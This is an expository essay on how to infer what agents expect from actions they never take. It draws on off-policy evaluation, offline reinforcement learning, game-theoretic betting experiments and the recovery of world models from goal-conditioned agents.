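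The importance-weighting estimator gives 0.3 here because leaving out the missing action amounts to giving it a reward of 0. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the size of the bias always equals the reward the target policy would get from unrecorded actions. The missing coverage shows up in the weights, which average 0.5 here but would average 1 in a long log with coverage.

Whether this bias understates or overstates a policy's value depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions 60% of the time and each has a reward of −1, the estimator misses a loss of 0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. An algorithm choosing between them could pick the bad one even with unlimited data. Sachdeva and colleagues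 tested remedies and found it particularly effective to consider only policies that seldom take unrecorded actions.

Sometimes the data can rank two policies without determining the value of either. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that unrecorded actions don't affect the comparison if both policies take them equally often in the same situations. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and two policies each take the same unrecorded action half the time. The rest of the time, the first takes a recorded action with a reward of 0.6 and the second takes a recorded action with a reward of 0.4. The first policy's average reward is between 0.3 and 0.8 and the second's is between 0.2 and 0.7, but the first is better by exactly 0.1.

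To narrow the range for a single policy, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing rewards. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action's expected reward is similar in similar situations, changing by at most a fixed number L for each unit of distance between them. If L = 1 and an action's expected reward is 0.6 in one situation, it must be between 0.4 and 0.8 in a situation 0.2 away.

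They tested this on an hour of data from Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site had shown users articles at random. From it they simulated the log of a more selective policy that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and used that log to evaluate less selective policies. With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those based only on the fact that a user either clicks or doesn't. Comparison with the original random data showed that a fitted model that predicted the missing clicks gave estimates that were too high.

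The log can show that L is too small, if recorded rewards change faster than L allows, but it can't confirm that L is large enough, because rewards may change faster where there are no records. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend asking how smooth the rewards would have to be for a given conclusion to hold. One of their policies was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5, and someone who knows the site can judge whether that limit is plausible. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses a similar smoothness assumption and reports a range even where coverage barely holds, so the answer doesn't depend on a handful of records.

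### Learned values for unrecorded actions

Many learning programs give an unrecorded action a single value instead of a range. In Q-learning, a standard method, the value of an action is the reward it brings plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody took in that situation. If its estimate is too high, the estimates for the actions that lead to it will tend to be too high as well.

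Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that if a learner stores its estimates in a table and trains only on a fixed log, those estimates converge to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, every action that was never recorded ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the learner's initial estimate for it. Learner A's estimate for the untried lever stays at 0 in the same way.

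A neural network generalises from the recorded actions, so training can also change its estimates for unrecorded actions, though it may not improve them. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. One agent in each pair chose all the actions. The other had the same design but different random starting values, and learned from the same data in the same order.

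The passive agents generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, on average across the games, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations. Ostrovski and colleagues note informally that the agents' estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less closely related for the rest. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew with training.

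Different starting values can't fully explain this. In another version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on new data from the original's play. The copy's play collapsed in all but the easiest games, although it had started with identical estimates. An agent that acts on an overestimate gets data showing that the estimate is too high. When 10–20% of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

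So even an observer with an agent's design and complete training data may not be able to tell what the agent expects from actions missing from those data. The experiment is from 2021, but *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) still found the problem in tasks where an action is a set of adjustable quantities. The recorded actions averaged 60–80% of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest learned values almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range, where there were no data.

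According to *SMAC* (2026), most current methods for learning from fixed logs keep the policy close to the recorded actions, exclude unrecorded actions from the updates, or deliberately lower their estimated values. Lowering the values is often sensible because it keeps a learner from pursuing rewards that don't exist. But if the log consists of the learner's own past behaviour, this lowers an action's estimate only because the learner hasn't taken it, which is how a spurious counterfactual arises. A low estimate may then reflect the designer's caution rather than the action's actual value.

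### Full coverage and the wrong ranking

Coverage isn't enough if the environment responds to the policy itself. Suppose the recorded policy takes one box 90% of the time against the Newcomb predictor that reads policies. On average, taking one box then pays 9 and taking both pays 14, and the log contains plenty of examples of each choice.

To evaluate a policy of always taking both boxes, the estimator weights the rounds in which both boxes were taken by 10 and the others by 0, which gives 0.1 × 10 × 14 = 14. For always taking one box, the estimate is 0.9 × (1/0.9) × 9 = 9. Both estimates are wrong because the predictor would respond to the new policy.

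| Target policy | Estimate from the log | True average |
|---|---|---|
| One box every time | 9 | 10 |
| One box 90% of the time | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| One box 89% of the time | 9.55 | 9.45 |
| Both boxes every time | 14 | 5 |

The estimator ranks the worst policy first, and a longer log would only bring its estimates closer to the wrong values. The cancellation that made it unbiased relied on q(a) being the same for both policies, but here q(a) changes with the policy. In effect, the estimator calculates what two-boxing would pay if the predictor still expected the old policy.

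The estimate is exactly right for the recorded policy, but it can't be trusted even for small changes. For example, moving from 90% to 89% one-boxing appears to gain 0.05 but actually loses 0.05. A designer who used such estimates to adjust the policy in small steps, with a fresh log for each step, would end up with an agent that always takes both boxes.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, find similar reversals in simulated games where other players adapt. They compared how proposed policy changes scored on a test that takes few resources with how they did once the environment had responded. In 51 of 90 cases, none of the changes that looked best on the test was among the best in use. In one set of experiments with Leduc poker, a simplified card game, 2.5% of the changes that looked like improvements made things worse when opponents had one step to respond, and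 51.7% did when opponents had eight. Wang and colleagues suggest saving more demanding realistic trials for cases where the result could change the decision, which still means running some of the new policies.

Records from several policies can also help. Suppose we have a second Newcomb log, from an agent that takes one box 10% of the time, with average payoffs of 1 for one box and 6 for both. If average payoffs change linearly with the probability of one-boxing, the two logs together imply that always taking one box pays 10 and always taking both pays 5, which is correct. But the logs would be the same if the predictor also filled the box for anyone who one-boxed less than 5% of the time, and then always taking both boxes would pay 15.

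The evaluator therefore needs a model of how the environment responds. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) builds one for a bank whose loan applicants adjust their finances to qualify. The bank sees each applicant's original details, tells those it rejects which changes would improve their chances, and records what they do. From their choices, the bank can infer how difficult they find such changes and predict how applicants would respond to a different lending policy. In simulations, the estimates of how a new policy would perform approached the true values as the number of applicants grew, but they were wrong when Vo and colleagues misstated how difficult applicants found the changes. The method also assumes that this difficulty follows a particular statistical distribution.

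### What would have happened and what the learner expected

Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward another policy would have received. A log can support this estimate without providing any evidence of what reward the learner thought that policy would receive, which is a separate, psychological question.

Suppose a technician overrides learners A and B in a tenth of their rounds, pulls the other lever for them and hides the payoffs of those pulls from them. The technician's log has coverage, and the levers' payoffs don't depend on the policy, so importance weighting correctly gives 8 for always pulling the other lever. The evaluator then knows that both learners lose 3 whenever they pull the safe lever. But the two learners' logs are the same, so they don't show that A still values the other lever at 0 while B still values it at 4.9.

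If the learners could see the payoffs, an observer who knew their step size could infer their original estimates from when each one switched levers. That evidence would come from the learners' reactions to the payoffs, and by the time the observer had it, both learners would have revised their estimates.

In Newcomb's problem, the evaluator's estimates may differ from the learner's. Suppose the evaluator calculates from the log that two-boxing yields 14 and one-boxing 9, and the learner takes one box 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the learner is knowingly giving up 5 a round and must therefore be following EDT. The evaluator could get the same figures from two different kinds of learner. One scores whole policies, and so expects more from one-boxing. The other scores single actions, but still has a low estimate for two-boxing that its few experiments haven't yet corrected.

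## Can bets reveal beliefs about choices that are never made?

A log of choices doesn't show what someone expects. The traditional way to find out is to offer them a bet. The philosopher Frank Ramsey built a theory of probability on this idea in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1954. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which its owner would act on it, not a feeling the owner could perceive. Ramsey wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run.

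A *side bet* is a wager added to a decision to show how probable the chooser thinks some event is. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if it rains. Someone who cares only about average winnings, and who would buy the ticket for 3 but not for 4, gives rain a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Side bets also work in games where everyone moves at once, because players can bet on each other's moves and settle the bets once the moves are revealed. They are harder to use when the bet is about an event that the players' own choices prevent.

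### Ann stays out

Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, uses a two-player game to explain the problem. Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob a payoff of 2 each. If she goes in, each of them picks B or S without seeing the other's pick.

| | Bob plays B | Bob plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays B | Ann 3, Bob 1 | 0 each |
| Ann plays S | 0 each | Ann 1, Bob 3 |

Suppose Ann and Bob both expect that if Ann went in, they would both play S. Ann would then get 1, so she stays out and takes 2. Going in is her untaken action, and she avoids it because of a counterfactual belief about Bob. If Bob would actually play B, she could get 3 by going in and playing B, but she can't learn this by staying out.

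Ann never goes in, so an experimenter can't check what Bob expects of her by waiting until she does and then offering him a bet on her next move. Asking Bob for probabilities beforehand doesn't work either, because the experimenter would have to divide the probability that Ann goes in and plays S by the probability that she goes in at all. Bob gives both a probability of zero, so the result is 0/0 again.

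Ann is sure that Bob would play S, and this belief doesn't require conditioning on an event of probability zero. But a bet on Bob's move pays out only if he moves, and he can't move if Ann stays out. She knows that nobody will settle the bet, so she loses nothing by betting carelessly. A bet large enough to make her enter would change the choice that the experimenter wanted to leave alone.

### Taking surprises seriously

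Siniscalchi's remedy combines a stricter standard of rationality with a new kind of experiment. The usual standard for games with several stages is *sequential rationality*, which requires a player's strategy to be the best one, given the player's beliefs, in each situation that the strategy allows to arise. *Structural rationality* is stricter because it also requires players, when they choose, to allow for later events that they think have no chance of happening.

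The definition starts from a player who has beliefs for every situation in which they might have to move, including situations they don't expect. A *perturbation* of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on over the other players' strategies. Each distribution gives every such situation some chance of arising, and the probabilities conditional on each situation get closer and closer to what the player believes there. A strategy s is structurally rational if some perturbation satisfies

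U(s, pₖ) ≥ U(t, pₖ) for every alternative strategy t and every k

where U is the payoff the player expects at the start of the game. The player has to treat surprises as possible, however unlikely, but needs no particular theory of how they come about.

Suppose Bob is sure that Ann will stay out, but thinks that if she did go in, she would play S with probability 0.9. He can have either a bet that pays 1 if she goes in and plays S, or a guarantee of 0.5 if she goes in. If the probability that she goes in is δ, the bet is worth 0.9δ and the guarantee 0.5δ. When δ is zero, both are worth nothing and Bob may pick either, but the bet is better for any positive δ, even one in a billion.

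For most payoffs, structural and sequential rationality recommend the same strategies. They recommend different ones when options tie, and bets on something the bettor thinks impossible always tie.

### An experiment with reported plans

The experiment has four steps.

1. Each player privately reports a complete plan for the game, including what they would do in situations they don't expect. They also choose between a bet on the others' plans and a guarantee.
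2. The experimenter picks one player at random. The others get a fixed payment, whatever they reported.
3. The selected player plays the game against the experimenter, who carries out the other players' reported plans. The selected player is free to depart from their own report.
4. A lottery with equal chances gives the selected player one of three prizes: the payoff from playing, the winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for having played consistently with the report.

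Ann's bet on Bob now pays out even if she stays out, because it depends on the plan Bob reported rather than on a move he never makes. She can trust his report because the bonus gives him a reason to tell the truth. Bob expects Ann to stay out, in which case he gets the bonus whatever he reported. But if she went in, he would lose the bonus for a false report, and a structurally rational Bob takes that possibility into account. The same possibility gives him a reason to choose carefully when he bets on Ann's plan.

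Siniscalchi's main theorem (Theorem 2) covers structurally rational players whose beliefs about one another's reports match their beliefs about how the others would play the original game. For such players, the experiment leaves the set of rational strategies unchanged, and their reports agree with their play. Their bets also give correct bounds on their beliefs. A player who prefers the bet to a guarantee of p thinks the event has a probability of at least p in the situation concerned, and one who prefers the guarantee thinks the probability is at most p. If Bob takes the bet over a guarantee of 0.8 but not over one of 0.95, his probability lies between the two, even if Ann never goes in.

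This result depends on structural rationality. In one of Siniscalchi's examples (Example 4), Bob is certain that Ann would play S if she went in, and the experimenter offers him a choice between a bet on this and a guaranteed 0.5. Bob takes the guarantee. Sequential rationality allows this, because he expects Ann to report that she will stay out, which would cancel both the bet and the guarantee. If the experimenter applied the theorem, they would conclude that Bob gives S a probability of at most 0.5, when he actually gives it 1. They couldn't detect the error from his choice alone, because a structurally rational Bob who doubted that Ann would play S would choose the same way.

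### Why not push Ann in?

It would be simpler to make Ann go in now and then, as forced exploration does with a learner. Siniscalchi objects that this can change the beliefs the experimenter is trying to measure.

Ann gets 2 by staying out and at most 1 by going in and playing S. If she chooses to go in, Bob can therefore infer that she means to play B, and he should play B too. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*. If Ann expects Bob to reason this way, she expects him to play B. But if the option of staying out is removed, going in no longer signals anything, and she may well expect him to play S. Her honest bets in the altered game would then show her beliefs about a different game. Sending her in at random after she has chosen to stay out creates a similar problem, because Bob can't be sure that she meant to go in.

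### Do people do what they say they would do?

Siniscalchi's experiment is a variant of the *strategy method*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. According to *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), Selten's subjects first played a game normally, then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most experimenters now use a shorter version in which each person states what they would do in every situation they might face, and the answer for the situation that arises becomes their move. In Siniscalchi's version, they only announce a plan, and the bonus rewards them for keeping to it.

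The strategy method is useful mainly because it collects data on rare situations. In one game that Brandts and Charness describe, a first player could take 550 for each player or pass the decision to the second player. Only 5 of 66 first players passed, so direct play would have produced 5 observations of second players' choices, while the strategy method produced 66.

Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct play. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine gave mixed results. The differences were clearest for punishment, where one player pays to reduce another's earnings.

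| Share of players who punished | Strategy method | Direct play |
|---|---|---|
| After a deceptive message and an unfavourable choice | 28% | 56% |
| After an accurate message and an unfavourable choice | 12% | 27% |
| After a selfish choice, where punishing was cheap | 0% | 42% |

The first two rows come from one experiment and the third from another. All five studies that compared rates of punishment or rejection found higher rates in direct play. People seem to be less vindictive when they imagine an insult than when they receive one. But in the first experiment, deception roughly doubled punishment under both methods, and Brandts and Charness knew of no case where changing the game had an effect under the strategy method but not in direct play.

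A much larger experiment, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had more than 8,000 participants play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, or a simple game of accepting or rejecting an offer. The choice of method made no apparent difference to how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But under the strategy method, fewer people rewarded defection or rejected fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes.

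There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that the two methods are equivalent if people care only about the money, but people may care about other things too, so a decision in one situation can affect how they feel about another. For example, someone who likes to appear consistent may answer a mean offer partly based on how they answered a generous one, even though only one of the offers will arrive.

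These comparisons can't cover actions that are never taken, because a stated plan can be checked against direct play only if direct play sometimes reaches the situation. In a trust experiment that Brandts and Charness review, the answers seemed to differ between methods for two of the amounts a first player could send, but direct play had produced only one observation of one amount and none of the other. When nobody ever enters a situation, the only evidence that people would do what they say there is that they usually do so elsewhere.

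### Odds on one's own choice

Siniscalchi's players bet only on one another's choices. An experimenter interested in an untaken action might prefer to ask the agent for odds on taking it, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have such odds while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued that it can't, or at least shouldn't, as did Isaac Levi, whose slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction."

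Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument, which learner B can illustrate. B values the safe lever at 5 and the untried lever at 4.9. Suppose B understands bets and can buy a ticket that costs 1 and pays 2 if B pulls the untried lever. Buying the ticket and pulling that lever is worth 5.9, so B does both. A ticket that costs 0.05 and pays 0.10 has the same odds but raises the value of the untried lever only to 4.95, so B refuses it. B's answer depends on the size of the gain, not on the odds, so the odds it accepts don't measure any probability.

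In Liu and Price's version of this point, a bet on an agent's own act just adds a reward for doing it. The bet may show something about the agent's preferences, but not how likely the agent thinks the act is.

That reward may be more useful to an observer of learners than the probability would have been. Learner B pulls the untried lever once the reward exceeds 0.1, while learner A, which values that lever at 0, needs more than 5. An observer who knows that both are greedy and value the safe lever at 5 can work out their estimates for the untried one. The same arithmetic applies to Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent needs a reward of more than 5 to take one box, whatever it thinks of the predictor. An EDT agent that thinks the predictor is right 70% of the time needs more than 1, provided the reward doesn't change its view of the predictor. But an EDT agent that thinks the predictor is only guessing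 also needs more than 5, so an observer couldn't tell from that threshold which theory the agent follows. The method also ends the situation it was meant to study, because the agent takes the action and starts to learn from it.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considers an agent that prefers option *a* to option *b* and can buy a ticket that pays S if it chooses *a*. The agent can buy the ticket and then choose *a*, so it should be willing to pay any price up to S. If betting odds measure probability, the agent must be certain that it will choose *a*. Levi also holds that an option is not really open to an agent if the agent is certain it won't choose that option. Only the best option would then be open, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

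Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the ticket and choose *a* isn't the same as being willing to buy the ticket. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi replies that the agent chooses the ticket and the option together, so it can't be unsure whether one will follow the other. Levi also denies having claimed that probabilities for one's own acts are incoherent. His claim is that they are useless in deliberation because an agent can't use them to evaluate its options.

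Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) gives a case where probabilities for your own acts are useful. You can shoot at a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Three people in ten have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and 70% of those with the lesion would shoot, against 10% of those without it. At first, shooting looks worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you became sure that you would shoot, shooting would look worth −5. Joyce, who defends CDT, argues that you shouldn't act on the first estimate, because it leaves out evidence you already have about what you are inclined to do.

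In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek also rejects the arguments against such probabilities and suggests several theoretical roles for them. Hájek argues that an agent usually has better evidence about its own choice than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only the onlookers could assign a probability to it. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply with the example of a detective who has just found new evidence and is still thinking it over. The detective knows more than the constable, but for that reason has no settled opinion yet.

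Liu and Price consider much of this dispute verbal, since Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey would not. The dispute matters less to an experimenter because Joyce and Rabinowicz both accept that ordinary bets don't measure these probabilities. Joyce calls them "difficult to measure", and Rabinowicz concludes that probability and betting odds can differ. An experimenter who infers a probability from such bets therefore assumes more than either of them defends. Demski's Dutch book against CDT also relies on a disputed assumption, because the bookmaker's prices depend on the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and Spohn and Levi could deny that the agent has such a probability.

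### Offering the bets to a program

Siniscalchi's theorem is about idealised players, so applying it to an artificial learner is an extrapolation. The learner would have to treat events it has ruled out as if they were still barely possible, and most learning algorithms have no rule for doing this. If a program's probability for an event is exactly zero, or so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its choice between bets on that event shows only how it breaks ties.

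Tiny positive probabilities don't help much if the program's choices are noisy. Suppose Bob is a softmax learner with a temperature of 1 and gives Ann a one in a million chance of going in. The bet is then worth 0.0000009 and the guarantee 0.0000005, so he picks the bet about 50.00001% of the time. An experimenter would need about 25 trillion choices for that preference to be as large as the typical sampling error. The lotteries in Siniscalchi's experiment would make the preference even harder to detect.

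The program must also be able to use its beliefs to evaluate a bet. Learner A has only an estimate for each lever, so a bet would be a third action whose value it had to learn by trying it. Its betting would then reflect what earlier bets had paid rather than what it believes about the untried lever. Each payout could also change the beliefs under study. If A lost a bet that the untried lever pays less than 5, and could connect the loss to the lever, it would have a reason to raise its estimate. The experimenter could avoid this by withholding the results or by offering the bets to a copy of the program with learning switched off, but both methods require a program that can already apply its beliefs to an unfamiliar choice.

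Copying also makes one of Rabinowicz's thought experiments practical. Rabinowicz imagines an agent who bets on its own future act and immediately forgets the bet, which stays in force but gives the agent no extra reason to act. This isn't feasible with people, but an experimenter can save a program's state, offer the program the bet, record the answer and restore the saved state before the program acts. If the program understands and believes this arrangement, its answer should show how likely it thinks it is to take the action later, but not what it thinks the action would lead to.

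Even if a program met every condition of the theorem, its bets would show only what it believes about other players' moves. That is enough in Ann's game because the rules fix the payoff for each pair of moves, so once we know what she expects Bob to do, we know what she expects to get by going in. Such bets aren't enough for the agents that take the five-dollar bill. The doubter would bet that the ten is counterfeit, and a bank could settle that bet. The prover knows that the ten is genuine and would win every bet about the bill. A bet on what it would get by taking the ten would never pay out, because it takes the five.

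The definition of structural rationality also partly assumes which decision theory a player uses, because it compares all of the player's strategies using the same probabilities for what the others do, as a CDT agent would. An EDT agent may cooperate with its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating there is never structurally rational, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that does so.

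When CDT and EDT lead to the same choice, bets about the other player may not distinguish them either. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both think that Newcomb's predictor is right 70% of the time, and both are sure that they will take both boxes. Both then think the opaque box is 70% likely to be empty, so they accept the same bets on the prediction, even though they have different reasons for taking both boxes.

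## Can giving the agent other goals reveal what it expects of unused actions?

A bet on the outcome of an action can't be settled until the agent takes that action. An observer who can change the agent's goal has another option, because an action that is useless for one goal may be the best one for another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

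Suppose the robot always looks for an engineer, and expects to find one 90% of the time. It never tries to repair the machine itself, which shows only that it gives the repair at most a 90% chance of success. We could make the search harder by requiring the robot to find two engineers, then three, then four. If it treats the searches as independent, it expects to succeed 81%, 73% and 66% of the time. If it still looks for engineers when it needs three but attempts the repair when it would need four, it must put the repair's chance of success between 66% and 73%.

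This calculation works only because we know the robot expects to find an engineer 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues avoid needing such knowledge by making the agent choose between two results of the same action.

### Setting an action against itself

Richens and colleagues study *goal-conditioned* agents, whose policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can require the agent to do something now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice of several sequences, any one of which the agent can complete. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

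Suppose a lever lights a green lamp with probability 0.3 and a red lamp otherwise, and the agent normally never pulls it. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it presses button *a*, then pulls the lever ten times and gets at most *k* greens, or if it presses button *b*, then pulls ten times and gets more than *k* greens. (In the proof, the buttons are two different first actions.) Both options require ten pulls, so the agent's choice of button shows only which result it thinks is more likely.

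| k | Chance of at most k greens | Chance of more than k greens | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | *b* |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | *b* |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | *a* |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | *a* |

The agent switches at k = 3, the median number of greens in ten pulls. An agent that always picks the more likely result would switch there only if the probability of green were between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pulls and a switch at k = 30, the range would narrow to 0.296–0.306.

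The algorithm uses only the agent's first action, so the experimenter can stop each run as soon as the agent presses a button. The agent never has to pull the lever and gets no experience that would change its beliefs about the lever. By contrast, rewarding learner B for pulling the untried lever reveals its estimate but also starts to correct it.

### How accurate the estimate is

Real agents make mistakes, which Richens and colleagues describe with a *failure rate* δ. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. With the lamps, an agent with a failure rate of one half could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4. It couldn't press *a* at k = 1, because 15% is less than half of 85%.

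If p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the maximum depth, their main theorem states that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 25 pulls has depth 51, because there is one sub-goal for the button and two for each pull (pulling the lever and getting the right lamp). For p = 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10. With a failure rate of 0.5, it is at most √(0.5/25) = 0.14. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, so even with a failure rate of 0.9, goals of depth 501 bring the limit back to 0.10.

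The bound is less useful for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, the error at depth 51 may be as large as 0.02, so the recovered model may omit the outcome. This matters for untaken actions, since an agent may avoid an action because it carries a small risk of disaster.

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which are competent only at goals they must reach at the next step. To light the green lamp immediately, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to do it, but not how likely that is. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The choices of an optimal myopic agent are therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for the probability of any given transition. Learner B also looked only at the next reward, but the observer could measure its estimate against the safe lever's payoff, which was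 known and changed. When only the goal changes, the observer has to use repeated pulls to measure the estimate, and a myopic agent doesn't plan that far ahead.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They built ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Each agent learned a world model from its experience and used it to plan for each goal. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, and it used a simpler set of either-or goals than the proof does.

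| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The estimates were still fairly accurate. For the agents with 10,000 steps of experience, they were off by only about 0.03 at the greater depths.

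For the agents with 500 steps, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error by only 0.002. By then the algorithm had probably recovered the agents' models almost exactly, and the remaining error was in the models themselves, because the agents had tried each action in each state only about five times on average. But they had learned from random behaviour, so they had not systematically avoided any action. The experiment therefore doesn't test the method on long-standing false beliefs about untaken actions.

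### When the belief is false

Suppose the lever lights the green lamp 80% of the time, but the agent has never pulled it and thinks the figure is 10%. The agent then switches to button *a* at k = 1, because it thinks it has a 74% chance of getting at most one green. The true chance is about four in a million, and pressing *b* would have made success almost certain. So the agent's failure rate on this goal is close to 1, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. An observer who relied on the guarantee anyway would conclude that the lever rarely lights the green lamp.

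Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if the observer assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to that model, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If it plans perfectly by its own model, the switch at k = 1 shows that the agent puts the probability of green between about 0.07 and 0.16. The method therefore finds the agent's counterfactual belief about an untaken action even though that belief is false.

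But the agent's choices can't confirm that assumption. An agent that switches at k = 1 may think green is rare, or it may know the true probability and plan badly. *World Models in Pieces* reaches the same conclusion about poor performance in general, so it certifies a recovered probability only if it is consistent with the true one, which the experimenter has to get from another source, such as a simulator. This check would reject an agent's false belief about an avoided action, but it might also reject a true belief combined with bad planning.

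In that paper's experiments, agents learned from 4,000 random steps and assumed that any action they hadn't tried was equally likely to lead to any state. As the goals got deeper, the error fell for certified transitions but stayed high for the rest. Another experiment put an agent in a maze of 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these lay on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach a pen and paper that lay elsewhere.

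The method also assumes that the agent uses the same beliefs for every goal. An agent might instead have a separate habit for each goal, and then its switches would reveal something about its training but no single belief. There is some evidence on this for language models. Earlier researchers found that the models could make contradictory choices when the same problem was framed differently. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that for the most capable models, a single hidden state was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts asking for different kinds of outputs or decisions. The reconstructions scored above 0.90 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

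That result makes it more plausible that an ordinary belief survives a change of task. A spurious counterfactual may not survive the change, because it depends on the agent not taking the action. The agent that takes the five can prove that the ten is worthless only because it doesn't take the ten, so a goal that led it to take the ten would remove the belief the observer wanted to measure.

### Agents that randomise or can't see where they are

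The original theorem covers agents that never randomise and always know what state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that lack either property, but with weaker guarantees.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its button, and then did its best, would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on every such goal, yet an observer would learn nothing about the lever from its choices. Randomising also loosens the limit on the error. For a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.18 when there are no failures, and from 0.13 to 0.28 when the failure rate is 0.4. In practice, the observer would also need many runs from the same starting point to tell which button the agent presses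 more often.

The result extends to agents that can't fully observe their environment. Such an agent may have no idea where it is, but it can meet these goals by wandering at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. It needs to know the lever's probabilities only when it chooses a button. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If all states looked the same and the goals concerned only what the agent could see, an agent could choose perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

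Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Written out in full, an either-or goal with 25 pulls lists more than 33 million permitted sequences of greens and reds. Each simpler goal lists only two sequences, a run of greens and a run of reds. If green has a probability of 0.3, the agent will prefer trying for three reds in a row (34%) to trying for one green (30%), but will prefer one green to four reds in a row (24%). An observer can tell from these two choices alone that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

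### The same model under either decision theory

Even if we recovered the agent's world model perfectly, we couldn't tell whether it follows CDT or EDT. The theorem assumes that an action's effects in a given state are fixed, which excludes policy-dependent environments. CDT and EDT therefore assign the same value to every plan, as with the two levers, and two agents with the same model press the same buttons whichever theory they follow.

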